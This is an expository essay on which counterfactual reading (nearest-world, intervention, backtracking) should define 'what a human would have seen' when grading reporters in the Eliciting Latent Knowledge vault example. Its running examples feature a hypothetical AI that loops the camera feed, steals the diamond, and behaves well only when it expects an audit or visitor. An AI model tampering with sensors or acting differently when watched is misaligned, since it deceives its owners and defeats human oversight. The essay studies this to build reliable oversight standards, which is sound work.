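# What would a human have seen? Choosing the counterfactual behind questions about AI-monitored situations

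## Why would anyone ask what a human would have seen?

If nobody has checked whether a diamond is still in its vault, one way to pose the question is to ask what a human would have seen had they inspected the vault. Philosophers use the term "counterfactual" for a statement about what would have been the case had something been different, and they call its "had ..." clause the antecedent. People use counterfactuals every day without a theory of them, but they need one when the thing they are asking about can adjust its behavior to the chance of being observed. This may happen when an artificial intelligence (AI) runs the locks, cameras and reports they rely on.

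### The SmartVault

The diamond and its vault come from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of keeping capable AI systems honest. A building full of sensors and actuators guards a single diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the actuators, so an AI works them. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. Humans rate the forecast footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure looks for the actions whose footage rates best.

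Nothing in this loop checks the diamond itself. One sequence of actions may keep the diamond on its pedestal while another swaps it for a fake or interferes with the camera, and if both produce the same footage, both get the same rating. From here on, "tampering" means making the evidence that humans see look good by means that do not depend on the fact it is meant to show. The simplest example is a looped feed, where the screen plays an old recording of the diamond while the pedestal stands empty.

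Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to have many independent sensors, but they are not satisfied with that solution. They think sufficiently sophisticated plans might get past any number of sensors, and they dislike a situation in which the owner keeps adding more to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. In a footnote, they count a human who visits the vault and writes a report as another kind of sensor. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself, so a human inspection can be tampered with like any other sensor reading.

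They themselves hope to use the information the predictor already has. If it correctly forecasts a diamond on screen because someone is going to interfere with the camera, the interference must figure somewhere in its calculations. So they add a component, the reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They consider training it on easy cases, where humans are sure what happened, but two very different reporters would pass this training.

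The direct translator reports what the AI takes to be the fact. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, while a human thinks in terms of "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and gives its place in the human's terms. The human simulator works out what a human would conclude from the footage and the list of actions alone, and reports that. On the easy cases the two give identical answers, so the training score cannot separate them. If the humans who supply the answers ever make a mistake, the score favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake. When the AI tampers in a way that humans cannot detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

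### From the camera to the visitor

Everyone wants the direct translator, but it is harder to say what makes its answers right. Christiano and colleagues concede that they have no precise way to specify the functions it should apply, or even to explain why such functions should exist. They can postpone this question because their method looks only for failures blatant enough to recognise without a definition. But anyone who wants to grade a reporter on a hard case has to specify the standard for a right answer.

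Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, takes this to be the central problem and calls it a problem of semantics, or assigning meanings. He objects to defining truth as correct prediction of observations, the definition suggested by training a system only to predict what it observes, because it leaves no room for truths about external objects. In the looped-feed example, a predictor that forecasts every frame of the loop makes no error about its observations, even though the diamond is gone.

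The counterfactual inspection standard can be seen as a repair to that answer. Under this standard, a question about a monitored situation means, or is answered by, what a human would have found on inspecting it. The human simulator's answers also concern what a human would think, but that human sees only the footage. If the human is inside the vault instead, looped footage no longer matters. The standard is also attractive because it seems not to require translating the AI's concepts into ours. However the predictor represents the room, whether as a cloud of atoms or in some way nobody has words for, a person standing at the pedestal can still tell whether there is a diamond on it.

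The visit has to be hypothetical. In the SmartVault, humans judge forecasts of what would result from actions not yet taken, so no one can visit the vault in the predicted state. Even when the question is about the vault as it is now, an owner who went to look every time would have little use for the AI's answers.

The idea is much older than AI. George Berkeley held in 1710 that if he said the table in his study existed while he was out of the room, he would mean that he might perceive it if he were there, or that some other mind did perceive it.

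### Meaning or test?

"Means, or is answered by" covers two claims of very different strength, and an argument against one can leave the other standing.

The strong claim is that "the diamond is in the vault" means the same as "had a human inspected the vault, the human would have seen a diamond". On the view Demski calls truth-functional semantics, the meaning of an assertion lies entirely in the conditions under which it is true or false. The two sentences must then have the same truth value in every situation, including those that involve tampering, so a single clear case in which one is true and the other false is enough to refute the claim.

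The weaker claim is that the hypothetical visit is a good test of whether the diamond is in the vault. What a visitor would see is evidence of where the diamond is but doesn't determine it, and that evidence may occasionally mislead. Similarly, a year-end count is a good test of how many crates are in a warehouse, even if the counter occasionally misses one behind a pillar, but "there are forty crates" doesn't mean that she would count forty. Errors ruin a test when they fall where they do the most damage, and the worry is that an AI that knows when the count will happen could cause such errors.

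Philosophers have found the same problem with the strong claim in a case without computers. In 1994 C. B. Martin described a dead electrical wire fitted with a device that senses when a conductor touches it and instantly makes the wire live. If anyone had touched the wire with a conductor, current would have flowed, yet the wire is dead. An AI in charge of a vault doesn't need to react that fast, as long as it knows beforehand which days someone is coming.

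The target can also be defined without a visitor. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, proposes asking whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Ordinarily the picture holds steady because the camera picks up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. That explanation fails if the feed is looped, since the picture no longer comes from that light. It also fails if a robber swaps the diamond for a replica that is perfect down to the last atom, even though a human visitor would see nothing wrong. So this standard is stricter than inspection in at least one respect. But it depends on a notion of "explanation" that the follow-up acknowledges was not yet adequate, whereas everyone has some idea of what it would mean to go and look. The best way to test whether that idea is firm enough is to try it on a case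 small enough to calculate.

### A vault in seven variables

The following vault and its numbers are invented for this purpose. The vault adds an audit schedule to the SmartVault and reduces the AI's role to a single decision. Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Variable | What it stands for | What sets it | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | an audit is on the schedule | background, probability 0.1 | 0 |
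| N | a human looks in on impulse | background, probability 0.02 | 0 |
| I | an inspection takes place | I = R or N | 0 |
| A | the AI removes the diamond and loops the feed | A = 1 − R | 1 |
| D | the diamond is in the vault | D = 1 − A | 0 |
| C | the camera shows a diamond | C = 1 | 1 |
| S | the inspector sees a diamond | S = D, when I = 1 | none |

The AI reads the schedule before anyone could arrive. If an audit is due, it leaves the diamond alone; if not, it takes the diamond and starts the loop. Its policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, is A = 1 − R. A = 1 is the action that policy produced on the day in question. The AI cannot know about an impulsive visit in advance, and in this version it can do nothing once the visitor is at the door. In the last equation, the inspector sees correctly whether the diamond is on the pedestal, which rules out fakes. Both simplifications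 favour the inspection standard, so any problem it has here is not due to a forgery.

A table like this is a structural causal model. It consists of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its causes, and background conditions (also called exogenous variables) that the model does not explain. Here the background conditions are R and N, so the model does not explain why the auditors chose one day over another or why a guard got curious.

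Each equals sign represents causation in one direction only, although as algebra the equations can be solved either way. Putting an audit on the schedule would keep the diamond in the vault, but carrying the diamond back by hand would not put an audit on the schedule. Christiano and colleagues use a related device, the Bayes net, which gives the probability of each variable's values given the variables it depends on. That is enough for prediction. A structural causal model puts all the chance into the background conditions, so the values of R and N determine everything else exactly. This lets us ask what would have happened on a particular day, rather than what usually happens.

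With two background conditions there are only four kinds of day. Taking R and N to be independent, their probabilities are simple products (0.9 × 0.98 for the first row, and so on):

| R | N | Probability | I | A | D | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.882 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 0 | 1 | 0.018 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.098 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

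The column for C never changes, so the camera carries no information. The diamond is in the vault one day in ten, and looking at the screen doesn't change that chance. The actual case is the top row, by far the most common, where there is no audit or curious guard and the diamond is gone but still appears on the screen. Asked whether the diamond is there, a human simulator that models a trusting viewer outputs "yes", and a direct translator outputs "no". Nobody inspected, so S has no value, and the inspection standard gives no answer unless we suppose an inspection that did not happen.

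### Three ways to suppose it

On the nearest-world reading, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, we look at the possible worlds most like ours in which a human did inspect the vault, and see what the human found. On the intervention reading, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, we set I to 1 regardless of R and N, written do(I=1), keep every other equation, and work out S. In backtracking, we keep every equation, including the one for I, and change the background conditions so that the inspection happens in the ordinary way.

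These accounts will disagree about the top row because "had a human inspected" could mean either an inspection on impulse or an audit. The table shows that an inspector who came on impulse would have found an empty pedestal, while one who came for an audit would have found a diamond.

Demski finds a similar ambiguity in the word "would" on the related question of how to elicit what an AI knows. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Demski imagines a predictor that sees the first domino of a row fall and concludes that the last one will fall too. If we reach in and hold up the last domino, the predictor still expects it to fall, because it has seen nothing different, so by Nozick's condition it did not know. We could instead ask what the predictor probably believes given that the last domino stays up. In that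 case, probably nobody pushed the first domino, so the predictor would not expect the last one to fall, and it meets Nozick's condition, as one would expect. Demski prefers this second reading, which uses conditional probability. His two readings differ from the three above, but they show that the choice of reading can matter even without deception.

This report combines ideas from separate literatures. The nearest-world account comes from the philosophy of language and metaphysics, intervention comes from statistics and computer science, and backtracking has a history in both. The vault example comes from AI alignment, where Christiano and colleagues list the specification of counterfactuals among the problems they are not working on. They still use counterfactuals in places, such as when they describe what it takes for a model to "know" something, and in an appendix they write that they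 have no idea how close their need for counterfactuals will be to other people's. None of the three alignment texts discussed above applies all three accounts to a tampered vault. Others may have done so, but the answers for this seven-variable vault are new calculations and should not be credited to Lewis, Pearl or the Alignment Research Center.

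## What does the clause mean if we look to the most similar possible world?

English has a special verb form for supposing something that did not happen, such as the inspection of the vault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals notes that after "Bob never danced", "if Bob danced" sounds wrong but "if Bob had danced" sounds fine. The nearest-world reading is the most widely held account of sentences with this verb form. A "world" here means a complete history of everything in it, from beginning to end.

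In the simplest version, from Robert Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968), "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in the most similar world where A holds. David Lewis, in *Counterfactuals* (1973), doubted that there is always one most similar world. Several might tie, or there might always be a closer one. For any world in which a line that is actually one inch long is slightly longer, for example, there is a closer world in which the excess is half as much. So Lewis compared worlds instead of picking one. On his account, as Schwarz states it in *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, the conditional is true if either A holds in no world, or some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A and without C.

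Lewis and Stalnaker disagree about cases where two possible visits to the vault are equally close to the actual world and the visitor finds a diamond on only one of them. Lewis would count both "she would have seen a diamond" and "she would have seen no diamond" as false. Stalnaker later argued that neither sentence is true or false. On either view the owner gets no answer, so the inspection standard can fail even when it doesn't give a wrong answer.

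### What makes one world more similar than another?

In 1975 Kit Fine raised an objection that anyone using this account has to answer. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear attack, and he never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and the signal fails in the wire is far more like ours than a world destroyed by war. So the account seems to imply that if he had pressed it, there would have been no war.

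Lewis replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). He accepted that the fizzle world is more similar in the everyday sense, but denied that the everyday sense is the relevant one. We should start from counterfactuals we already accept and work out which kind of similarity would make them true. He arrived at four criteria, in order of importance:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of the actual laws of nature.
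2. Make the region of space and time where the two worlds match perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate match, even in things we care about a great deal.

Lewis used "miracle" to mean only an event that breaks the laws of our world. He needed miracles because he wanted his account to work even if the laws are deterministic, meaning that the complete state of the world at one time fixes its state at every other time. Under such laws, a world that differs from ours at one moment and breaks none of our laws must differ from ours at every moment, so keeping the actual past requires a miracle. In Nixon's case, a few extra neurons fire in his head shortly before he presses the button, and everything before that is exactly as it was. Lewis counts this world as closer to ours than one with no miracle and a different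 past, because a perfect match over all earlier history outweighs one tiny miracle.

Under the same ranking, the closest world is one where the war happens, not one with the fizzle. A second tiny miracle could stop the signal in the wire and prevent the war, but it would not restore a perfect match. Nixon would still remember pressing the button, his fingerprint would be on it, and light reflected from his hand would already have left through the window. Removing all these traces would take a great many miracles of different kinds in different places, and the most important criterion is to avoid such widespread violations. The second miracle therefore adds a violation and gains only an approximate match, which counts for little or nothing.

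### A guard at the door

In the vault example, suppose the AI reads the audit schedule at eight in the morning and acts at ten, and the question is what a human would have seen at noon. On the actual day, a guard happens to walk past the vault door at noon and doesn't stop.

The smallest change to history that produces an inspection is to have her change her mind at 11:59. A few neurons fire differently, she becomes curious, and she opens the door. In the terms of the earlier table, N becomes 1 and R stays at 0. The AI took the diamond almost two hours before the change, so the theft is part of the history that the two worlds share exactly. She sees an empty pedestal while the screen outside still shows a diamond. The inspection standard correctly gives the answer "no diamond".

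An audit would also put a human in the vault at noon, but someone would have had to schedule it before the AI looked at eight. A world with an audit therefore loses four hours of perfect match with the actual world without becoming more similar in any other way. Audits are five times as common as impulsive visits in this model, but frequency is not among Lewis's criteria, so the most similar world may not be a typical one.

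The nearest-world reading works best in this case. The AI has a policy of deceiving auditors and carries it out competently, but the imagined visit comes too late for the AI to respond.

### The quarrel between Jim and Jack

Lewis thought counterfactuals were vague and that context settles part of the vagueness, so he did not claim that these criteria govern every counterfactual. His example comes from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel. Then Jack would be his usual generous self and help.

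Both lines of thought are persuasive, but they cannot both be right if the vagueness is settled the same way for each. Lewis thought the first conclusion, that Jack would refuse, follows from the standard way of settling it, which holds the past fixed. Someone who reasons from Jim's pride back to yesterday's quarrel is "backtracking", which uses a special way of settling the vagueness that lets the past differ. The phrase "would have to have been" often signals this change.

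Anyone who knows the vault company's habits can reason the same way. "Nobody goes in there except for an audit. So if a human had inspected the vault, there would have to have been an audit, the AI would have seen it on the schedule, and she would have found the diamond." *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) uses a case of Frank Jackson's with the same structure. Suppose you are standing at a tenth-floor window above a concrete pavement. You can say that if you had jumped, you would have died. You can also say that if you had jumped, it would only have been because someone had put up a safety net, so you would have survived. The scheduled audit plays the same role as the net, because the AI behaves well whenever an audit is scheduled.

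In ordinary talk this flexibility does little harm, because people notice when the topic has moved. It is more serious for an owner who wants to grade an AI's answers. If the question is only "what would a human have seen?", an AI that answers "a diamond" has given the right answer on one of the ways Lewis allows of settling the vagueness. The owner would have to write the intended resolution into the question. (Later theorists gave backtracking exact rules of its own, using causal models.)

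### A guard three hours away

Asking for the standard resolution is not always enough. Suppose the nearest person to the vault is a guard who needs at least three hours to reach it by road. To look at the pedestal at noon, she has to set off by nine. The small change in her mind must now come before nine, over an hour before the AI acts.

What she finds depends on whether the AI learns that she is coming. In the original table it could not foresee an impulsive visit. Relax that assumption and add a variable E, which is 1 if the AI spots someone on the road to the vault before ten. The AI's equation becomes A = 1 − (R or E), so it leaves the diamond alone if it expects a visitor of either kind. These are the results for the same actual day, when the diamond is gone:

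| Where the nearest guard is | When her decision changes | What the AI expects at ten | What she sees at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the vault door | 11:59 | no visitor | an empty pedestal |
| three hours away, and the AI does not spot her | just before 9:00 | no visitor | an empty pedestal |
| three hours away, and the AI spots her | just before 9:00 | a visitor | the diamond |

In the last row the inspection standard gives the wrong answer. The actual vault is the same in every row, and the answer changes only because of the guard's home address and a roadside camera. If she could reach the vault in under two hours, she could set off after the AI had acted, and the answer would go back to "an empty pedestal". The nearest-world reading fails when the AI can see visitors coming and every visitor has to travel a long way.

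With another small miracle, such as a single flipped bit that makes the roadside camera miss her car, the AI would take the diamond at ten, as it actually did. This would give the right answer, but it has the same problem as the fizzle in Nixon's wire. Light covers the distance of a three-hour drive in about a thousandth of a second, so by ten the vault would no longer match the actual vault particle for particle. The flipped bit adds a violation of law and produces only an approximate match. If Lewis's criteria rule out the fizzle, they also rule out the faulty camera, and his reply to Fine commits him to the diamond in the last row.

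We could also keep all of history up to noon and have the guard appear at the pedestal out of nowhere. Dorr considers a similar case, asking what would have happened if a man who was in his kitchen at noon had started driving to Princeton then. If every earlier fact stays the same, he has to move instantly from the kitchen to the car. He would be so startled that he might crash, unless further miracles kept him calm and filled the gap he left in the kitchen air. Dorr adds that if someone was filming in the kitchen, another miracle would have to alter the recording of the minute before noon so that it showed an empty room. A guard who appeared in the vault this way would need similar miracles for her report to be useful. Lewis's most important criterion rules out this option anyway, because moving a whole person is a very big miracle.

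### Does a small late miracle really favour the past?

None of the four criteria mentions past or future, because Lewis did not want to rule out backward causation by definition. He based the preference for the past on what he took to be a fact about our world. A small miracle is enough to leave actual history, he thought, but rejoining it afterwards takes an enormous one, because every event leaves so many traces. Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that Lewis was wrong about this.

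In Elga's example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at eight o'clock, and we look for the nearest world in which she does not. Lewis would choose a world where a few of her neurons change just before eight and she puts the egg back in the refrigerator. Elga describes a rival world that exactly matches the actual one after 8:05, with the cooked egg, Gretta's memory of cracking it and a neighbour's videotape of her doing so. Lewis would say that only a huge miracle could produce so many false traces at 8:05.

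Elga disagrees because of what happens when the laws are run backwards from the actual state at 8:05. The egg uncooks, vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it, and together they throw it up into its shell, which seals around it. This requires vast numbers of particles to move in exact coordination. Among all the microscopic arrangements that look like a cooked egg in a pan, only a tiny, scattered fraction lead back to a raw egg, so almost any small change produces an arrangement that doesn't. If a few molecules of the pan are shifted, they knock their neighbours off course. The disturbance spreads, the converging vibrations never form, and the egg stays in the pan.

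Read forward in time, this is a history in which nobody cracked the egg. It started long ago as a puddle of rotten slime and gradually became fresher until, at 8:05, it looked as if someone had just fried it. Gretta's memory and the videotape came about in equally strange ways. Yet only a few molecules broke a law, and the whole future matches ours. On his two most important criteria, Lewis has no reason to count the world he favors as closer to ours.

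Elga's argument does not directly produce a nearby world where a guard looks in at noon and everything afterwards is as if she hadn't, because the egg case removes an event while the vault clause adds one. But it takes away Lewis's general reason for thinking that such a world must be far off. It also weakens the hope that enough independent traces guarantee the truth. Lewis believed that the many traces of an event could not lawfully have come about without it, but in Elga's egg case a tiny change makes all of them false. Those false traces depend on a coincidence among particles that nobody should expect to meet, so for someone protecting a diamond, a competent AI with access to the cameras is the more pressing danger.

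Lewis's defenders have at least two possible replies. In a 1986 postscript, Lewis proposed that in worlds with chance, remarkable coincidences should count against similarity even when they break no law. Slime turning back into breakfast is plausibly such a coincidence. Another reply changes what counts as perfect match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* reports Francis Fairbairn's observation that other counterexamples to Lewis assume that a match after the miracle counts, in addition to the unbroken stretch before it. If only the earlier stretch counts, Elga's world also gets no credit for its later match. This builds a direction of time into the criteria, which Lewis wanted to avoid because he was trying to explain that direction. The vault's owner just needs a usable standard, and can stipulate that only the past counts.

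### Keeping the laws instead

If the laws are deterministic, the state of the world long ago together with the laws entails that the guard walks past at noon. So if she had stopped, either some law would have failed or the distant past would have been different. Lewis holds that a law would have failed, but Dorr thinks the laws would have held and the distant past would have been different.

His main argument concerns Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law that is true. There is no glass of water on Frank's lectern. If the distant past would have been exactly the same had somebody put one there, the law would have been false, and Frank would have spent his career defending a mistake. Nobody believes that a glass of water would make this difference. The same reasoning would let Frank console himself about any foolish thing he did, because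 if he hadn't done it, his life's work would have been wrong.

One might answer with the reverse case, in which someone has staked her career on a claim about the early universe that, together with the laws, rules out the glass. Dorr replies that no human being could state such a claim directly, since it would involve a huge number of quantities to an absurd number of decimal places. She could only describe it indirectly, as whatever it was about the early universe that ruled out a glass on this lectern, so it is hardly surprising that her success depends on the glass.

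Lewis worried that a slightly different past would not stay close to the actual one for long, because small differences grow. Dorr's argument relies on that growth. In the deterministic theories physicists take seriously, an initial state close enough to the actual one leads to a history that stays as close as you like for as long as you like. Because small differences eventually grow quickly, histories that have stayed close until a given moment can then have very different outcomes. Dorr argues that when a roulette wheel spins, each number wins in some history that was almost exactly like ours until the spin. The same goes for whether a given neuron fires.

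Dorr's account and Lewis's agree about the guard at the door. On Dorr's account, the most similar world has always differed from the actual one in ways too small for anyone to notice, and at 11:59 the difference makes her curious. The AI still took the diamond at ten, so she finds the pedestal empty.

The distant guard is a different case, and it closely resembles an example from Dorr. Suppose that everyone in line for the presidency was in Washington yesterday. It seems that if a big comet had hit the city yesterday afternoon, the country would have been left without a president. But no comet was anywhere near, so for one to hit, its path would have had to be different for weeks or perhaps years. Astronomers would then probably have seen it, and the government would have ordered an evacuation. Dorr allows two responses. We could accept this reasoning and give up the original claim. Or we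 could keep the approximate history of the Earth, including what the astronomers observed, and suppose that unlikely movements of air in front of their telescopes hid the comet.

In the vault case, accepting the second thought means that the AI sees the guard and leaves the diamond. Keeping the astronomers' observations corresponds to keeping whatever the AI had observed by ten, in which case it misses the guard and takes the diamond. Dorr's account is more flexible here than Lewis's criteria, which rule out the faulty camera, but the speaker has to decide what to keep, and that decision determines the answer.

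Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, tries to keep both the laws and the initial conditions, on readings that hold fixed whatever is causally independent of a person's choice. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, explains the proposal but is not convinced. Holguín and Teitel, in *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, think the dispute over miracles goes wrong from the start by ignoring how far counterfactuals depend on context. The vault example gives their view some support. In the case of the guard at the door, it makes no difference whether we change the laws or the microscopic past, while the case of the guard on the road depends entirely on whether we hold the AI's ignorance fixed.

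### An AI that acts partly at random

So far the AI's policy has involved no chance. If the AI uses a random device to decide whether to steal, we also need to know whether the device would have given the same result had a guard been on her way. Philosophers have argued about this problem, called Morgenbesser's coin after Sidney Morgenbesser, since the 1970s.

*Morgenbesser's Coin*, by Loewenstein, gives a version in which a machine fires a single photon at two slits when someone presses a button. The coin lands heads if the photon goes left and tails if it goes right, and the chances are even. A man called Lucky bets on tails, and the coin lands heads. His bet has no effect on the machine. Most people judge that if he had bet on heads, he would have won.

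Lewis's first three criteria do not support this judgement. The toss comes after the small change in Lucky's mind, when perfect match has already ended, so a world in which the coin lands heads again has only approximate match in its favour. Lewis knew of the case and left open whether approximate match should count a little or not at all. He remarked that different cases come out differently and that he would like to know why.

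Giving a little weight to matches in particular facts does not reliably help, as Loewenstein explains, drawing on Jonathan Schaffer. Suppose Lucky bets on tails, the coin lands heads, and he loses. A world where he bets on heads and the coin lands heads matches ours in the toss. A world where he bets on heads and the coin lands tails matches ours in Lucky's losing. Either match might have the wider consequences. The forum post *counterfactuals thick and thin* makes a similar point with variables. Someone guesses heads and the coin lands tails. If we change the guess and keep the coin fixed, the coin still lands tails. If we change the guess and keep the fact that guess and coin disagree, the coin lands heads. The second choice is silly, but we need a causal account of the situation to say why.

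Schaffer and others therefore change the criteria so that only facts causally independent of the antecedent count towards similarity. The toss is independent of Lucky's bet, so it stays the same, but whether he wins depends on his bet and can change.

Now suppose the vault's AI consults a quantum device at ten, which produces a number between 0 and 1. If the AI expects no visitor, it takes the diamond when the number is below 0.7. If it expects one, it takes the diamond only when the number is below 0.1. On the actual day, the AI expects nobody and the number is 0.4, so it takes the diamond.

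If the guard changes her mind at 11:59, the draw has already happened and stays at 0.4. If she sets off before nine and the AI doesn't notice, she is in Lucky's position, because the draw comes after the change and does not depend on it. With the causal repair, the number is still 0.4 and she finds an empty pedestal. Without the repair, the device draws again, and she has a 70 per cent chance of finding an empty pedestal and a 30 per cent chance of finding the diamond. On Lewis's account, it is then not true that she would have seen an empty pedestal, although the actual pedestal is empty. If the AI does notice her, the repair still keeps the draw at 0.4, but she finds the diamond because the theft also depends on the threshold, which her approach has lowered to 0.1.

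### Would the coin have landed the same way?

Michael Slote, who first reported Morgenbesser's case in print, replied that if he had bet differently, the coin might not have landed the same way. Goodsell (2021), in *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin*, shows that this view has implausible consequences, using cases modelled on Dorothy Edgington's. In one, your rival wins a random lottery at odds of a million to one. On Slote's view, if you had scratched your nose a moment earlier, your rival would almost certainly have lost. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, describes a man who narrowly misses a plane that then crashes because of a chance event. It seems sensible for him to be relieved and to think that he would probably be dead if he had caught it.

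Loewenstein nevertheless argues that the usual judgement may be mistaken. In everyday life, most outcomes are close to certain once the relevant details are in place. If a basketball shot has a 99.9 per cent chance of going in, we can say that it would still have gone in had some irrelevant detail been different, and almost never be wrong. We may carry this habit over to a photon, whose outcome is not close to certain. She also questions Schaffer's reason for treating causally dependent facts differently, which is that we should expect effects to vary with their causes. Suppose Lucky had pressed the button instead of the woman who did. The result would then have depended causally on him, yet the chance of heads would still have been one half, so we have no more reason to expect a different result than in the betting case.

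Goodsell's own argument uses infinitely many causally isolated coins, all of which happen to land heads. It seems that any one of these coins would still have landed heads if the others had landed in a normal mixture, with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. But adding one coin to an infinite collection never changes whether the collection is a normal mixture, so "the others landed in a normal mixture" and "all of them, including this one, landed in a normal mixture" are necessarily equivalent. If equivalent antecedents have the same consequences, this coin would still have landed heads if the whole collection had been a normal mixture. The same reasoning applies to every coin, which would leave none to land tails. Goodsell concludes that we should not have accepted the judgement about the single coin.

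The argument relies on the principle that necessarily equivalent antecedents can be swapped. Stalnaker and Lewis both build this principle into their theories, but Fine has used a similar puzzle to argue against it. The argument is a good reason to doubt that the usual judgement holds in every case, and a weaker reason to let the vault's draw vary. An owner who defines a standard for one machine can require that the recorded number stay the same, without claiming that English works this way.

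Many programs avoid the problem because their random numbers come from a formula and a starting value called a seed. If the program fixes the seed before nine and the guard's journey has no effect on the generator, the same laws produce the same number at ten, and nobody needs a special rule about chance. But if the AI uses one extra random number to process an alert from the roadside camera, every later draw shifts one place along the sequence. The draw at ten then depends on the guard, even if the AI dismisses the alert.

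Requiring causal independence would make Lewis's account circular, because he hoped to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals. The vault's owner isn't trying to explain causation and so can rely on it, and the vault's equations already specify which variables depend on which. Given those equations, we can ask, as Pearl did when he objected to miracles, why we should rank whole worlds at all.

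## What does the clause mean if we change only the inspection?

Pearl's intervention do(I=1) changes only one equation in the vault model, I = R or N, which determines whether an inspection takes place. Using it doesn't require ranking possible worlds or explaining why the visitor came.

### Abduction, action, prediction

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, divides the calculation into three steps. For the vault they go like this:

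1. Abduction: work out the background conditions from what happened. Nobody inspected, and I = R or N, so R and N were both 0.
2. Action: replace I = R or N by I = 1.
3. Prediction: solve the remaining equations. R is still 0, so A = 1 − R = 1 and the AI takes the diamond. Then D = 0 and S = 0, so the inspector sees no diamond.

The second step must delete the old equation because, with R and N both at 0, that equation gives I = 0, which would contradict the added I = 1. Pearl notes that Herbert Simon and Nicholas Rescher came close to his definition in 1966 but could not resolve this contradiction because they had no operation for deleting an equation.

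Often the evidence does not settle the background conditions, and then the answer is a probability. Let u be one complete setting of the background conditions, e the evidence, and Yₓ(u) the value Y takes in setting u when we force X to x. Then:

P(Yₓ = y | e) = the sum of P(u | e) over every u for which Yₓ(u) = y

Suppose, for example, that the auditors cancel one scheduled audit in five at the last minute, after the AI has acted. The owner knows only that nobody came. Either no audit was scheduled and no guard got curious (0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882), or the auditors cancelled and no guard got curious (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.0196). The second case accounts for 0.0196 / 0.9016, or about 2.2 per cent, of the days when nobody came. This is the chance that a visitor would have seen the diamond, and it exactly equals the chance that the diamond is in the vault.

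Forcing I leaves A and D unchanged, because I causes neither, so the inspector sees whatever is on the pedestal. On all four kinds of day in the original table, "she would have seen a diamond" is therefore true exactly when the diamond is there, as the strong claim about meaning requires. This result holds only if nobody can fool the inspector and her visit doesn't affect the diamond. An AI that could react to a visitor at the door would break the second condition, because do(I=1) keeps every equation downstream of the visit.

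Supposing that a visit took place is different from learning that one did. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences he credits to the philosopher Ernest Adams. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". In the first sentence, we treat Oswald's innocence as something we have learned and keep the fact that Kennedy was killed. In the second, we change the model so that Oswald doesn't kill Kennedy, and whether Kennedy still dies depends on what follows from that change.

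The vault has a similar pair. Suppose the owner has been away and doesn't know whether anyone inspected. The chance that if a human inspected the vault, she saw a diamond is about 85 per cent, because days with an inspection have a total probability of 0.118 and audit days account for 0.100 of it. But the chance that a human would have seen a diamond had someone sent her in regardless of the schedule is only 10 per cent. The two figures differ because the AI reads the schedule.

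### Two vaults with one schedule

Pearl and Alexander Balke devised the twin network, a diagram that shows both the actual and the supposed day. The actual side contains the vault's variables, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The supposed side repeats every variable except R and N, with a star on each copy. R and N appear only once, with arrows into both sides, because the supposed day has the same schedule and the same incurious guard. On the supposed side, the arrows into I* are removed and I* is set to 1. Observing I = 0 on the actual side fixes R at 0, and R = 0 gives A* = 1, D* = 0 and S* = 0 on the supposed side.

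The diagram also saves work. According to *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021), background conditions that start out independent usually become dependent after abduction. If the owner learned that somebody did inspect, R and N would become linked, since without an audit it must have been an impulse. Tracking all such links among hundreds of background conditions takes a lot of computation. The twin network avoids this by using ordinary probability calculations on a larger diagram. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) shows that the extra computation is limited, because the twin network's treewidth, a measure of how tangled it is, is at most twice the original diagram's, plus one.

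Sharing the background conditions also handles an AI that acts partly at random. The number its quantum device produces at ten o'clock is a background condition, so it appears once in the diagram and is 0.4 on both sides. The intervention reading therefore needs no special rule for Morgenbesser's coin.

The answer to a counterfactual question depends on where the chance comes in, and statistics alone may not settle that. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, give the example of Ann and Bob, who are both absent from a party. In the past, Bob came 90 per cent of the time when Ann came and stayed away 90 per cent of the time when she stayed away. If his exceptions are due to illness or deadlines, there is a 90 per cent chance that he would have come tonight if she had. But if he makes exceptions only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does,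 the chance is 100 per cent, because the fact that they both stayed away proves that he isn't angry tonight.

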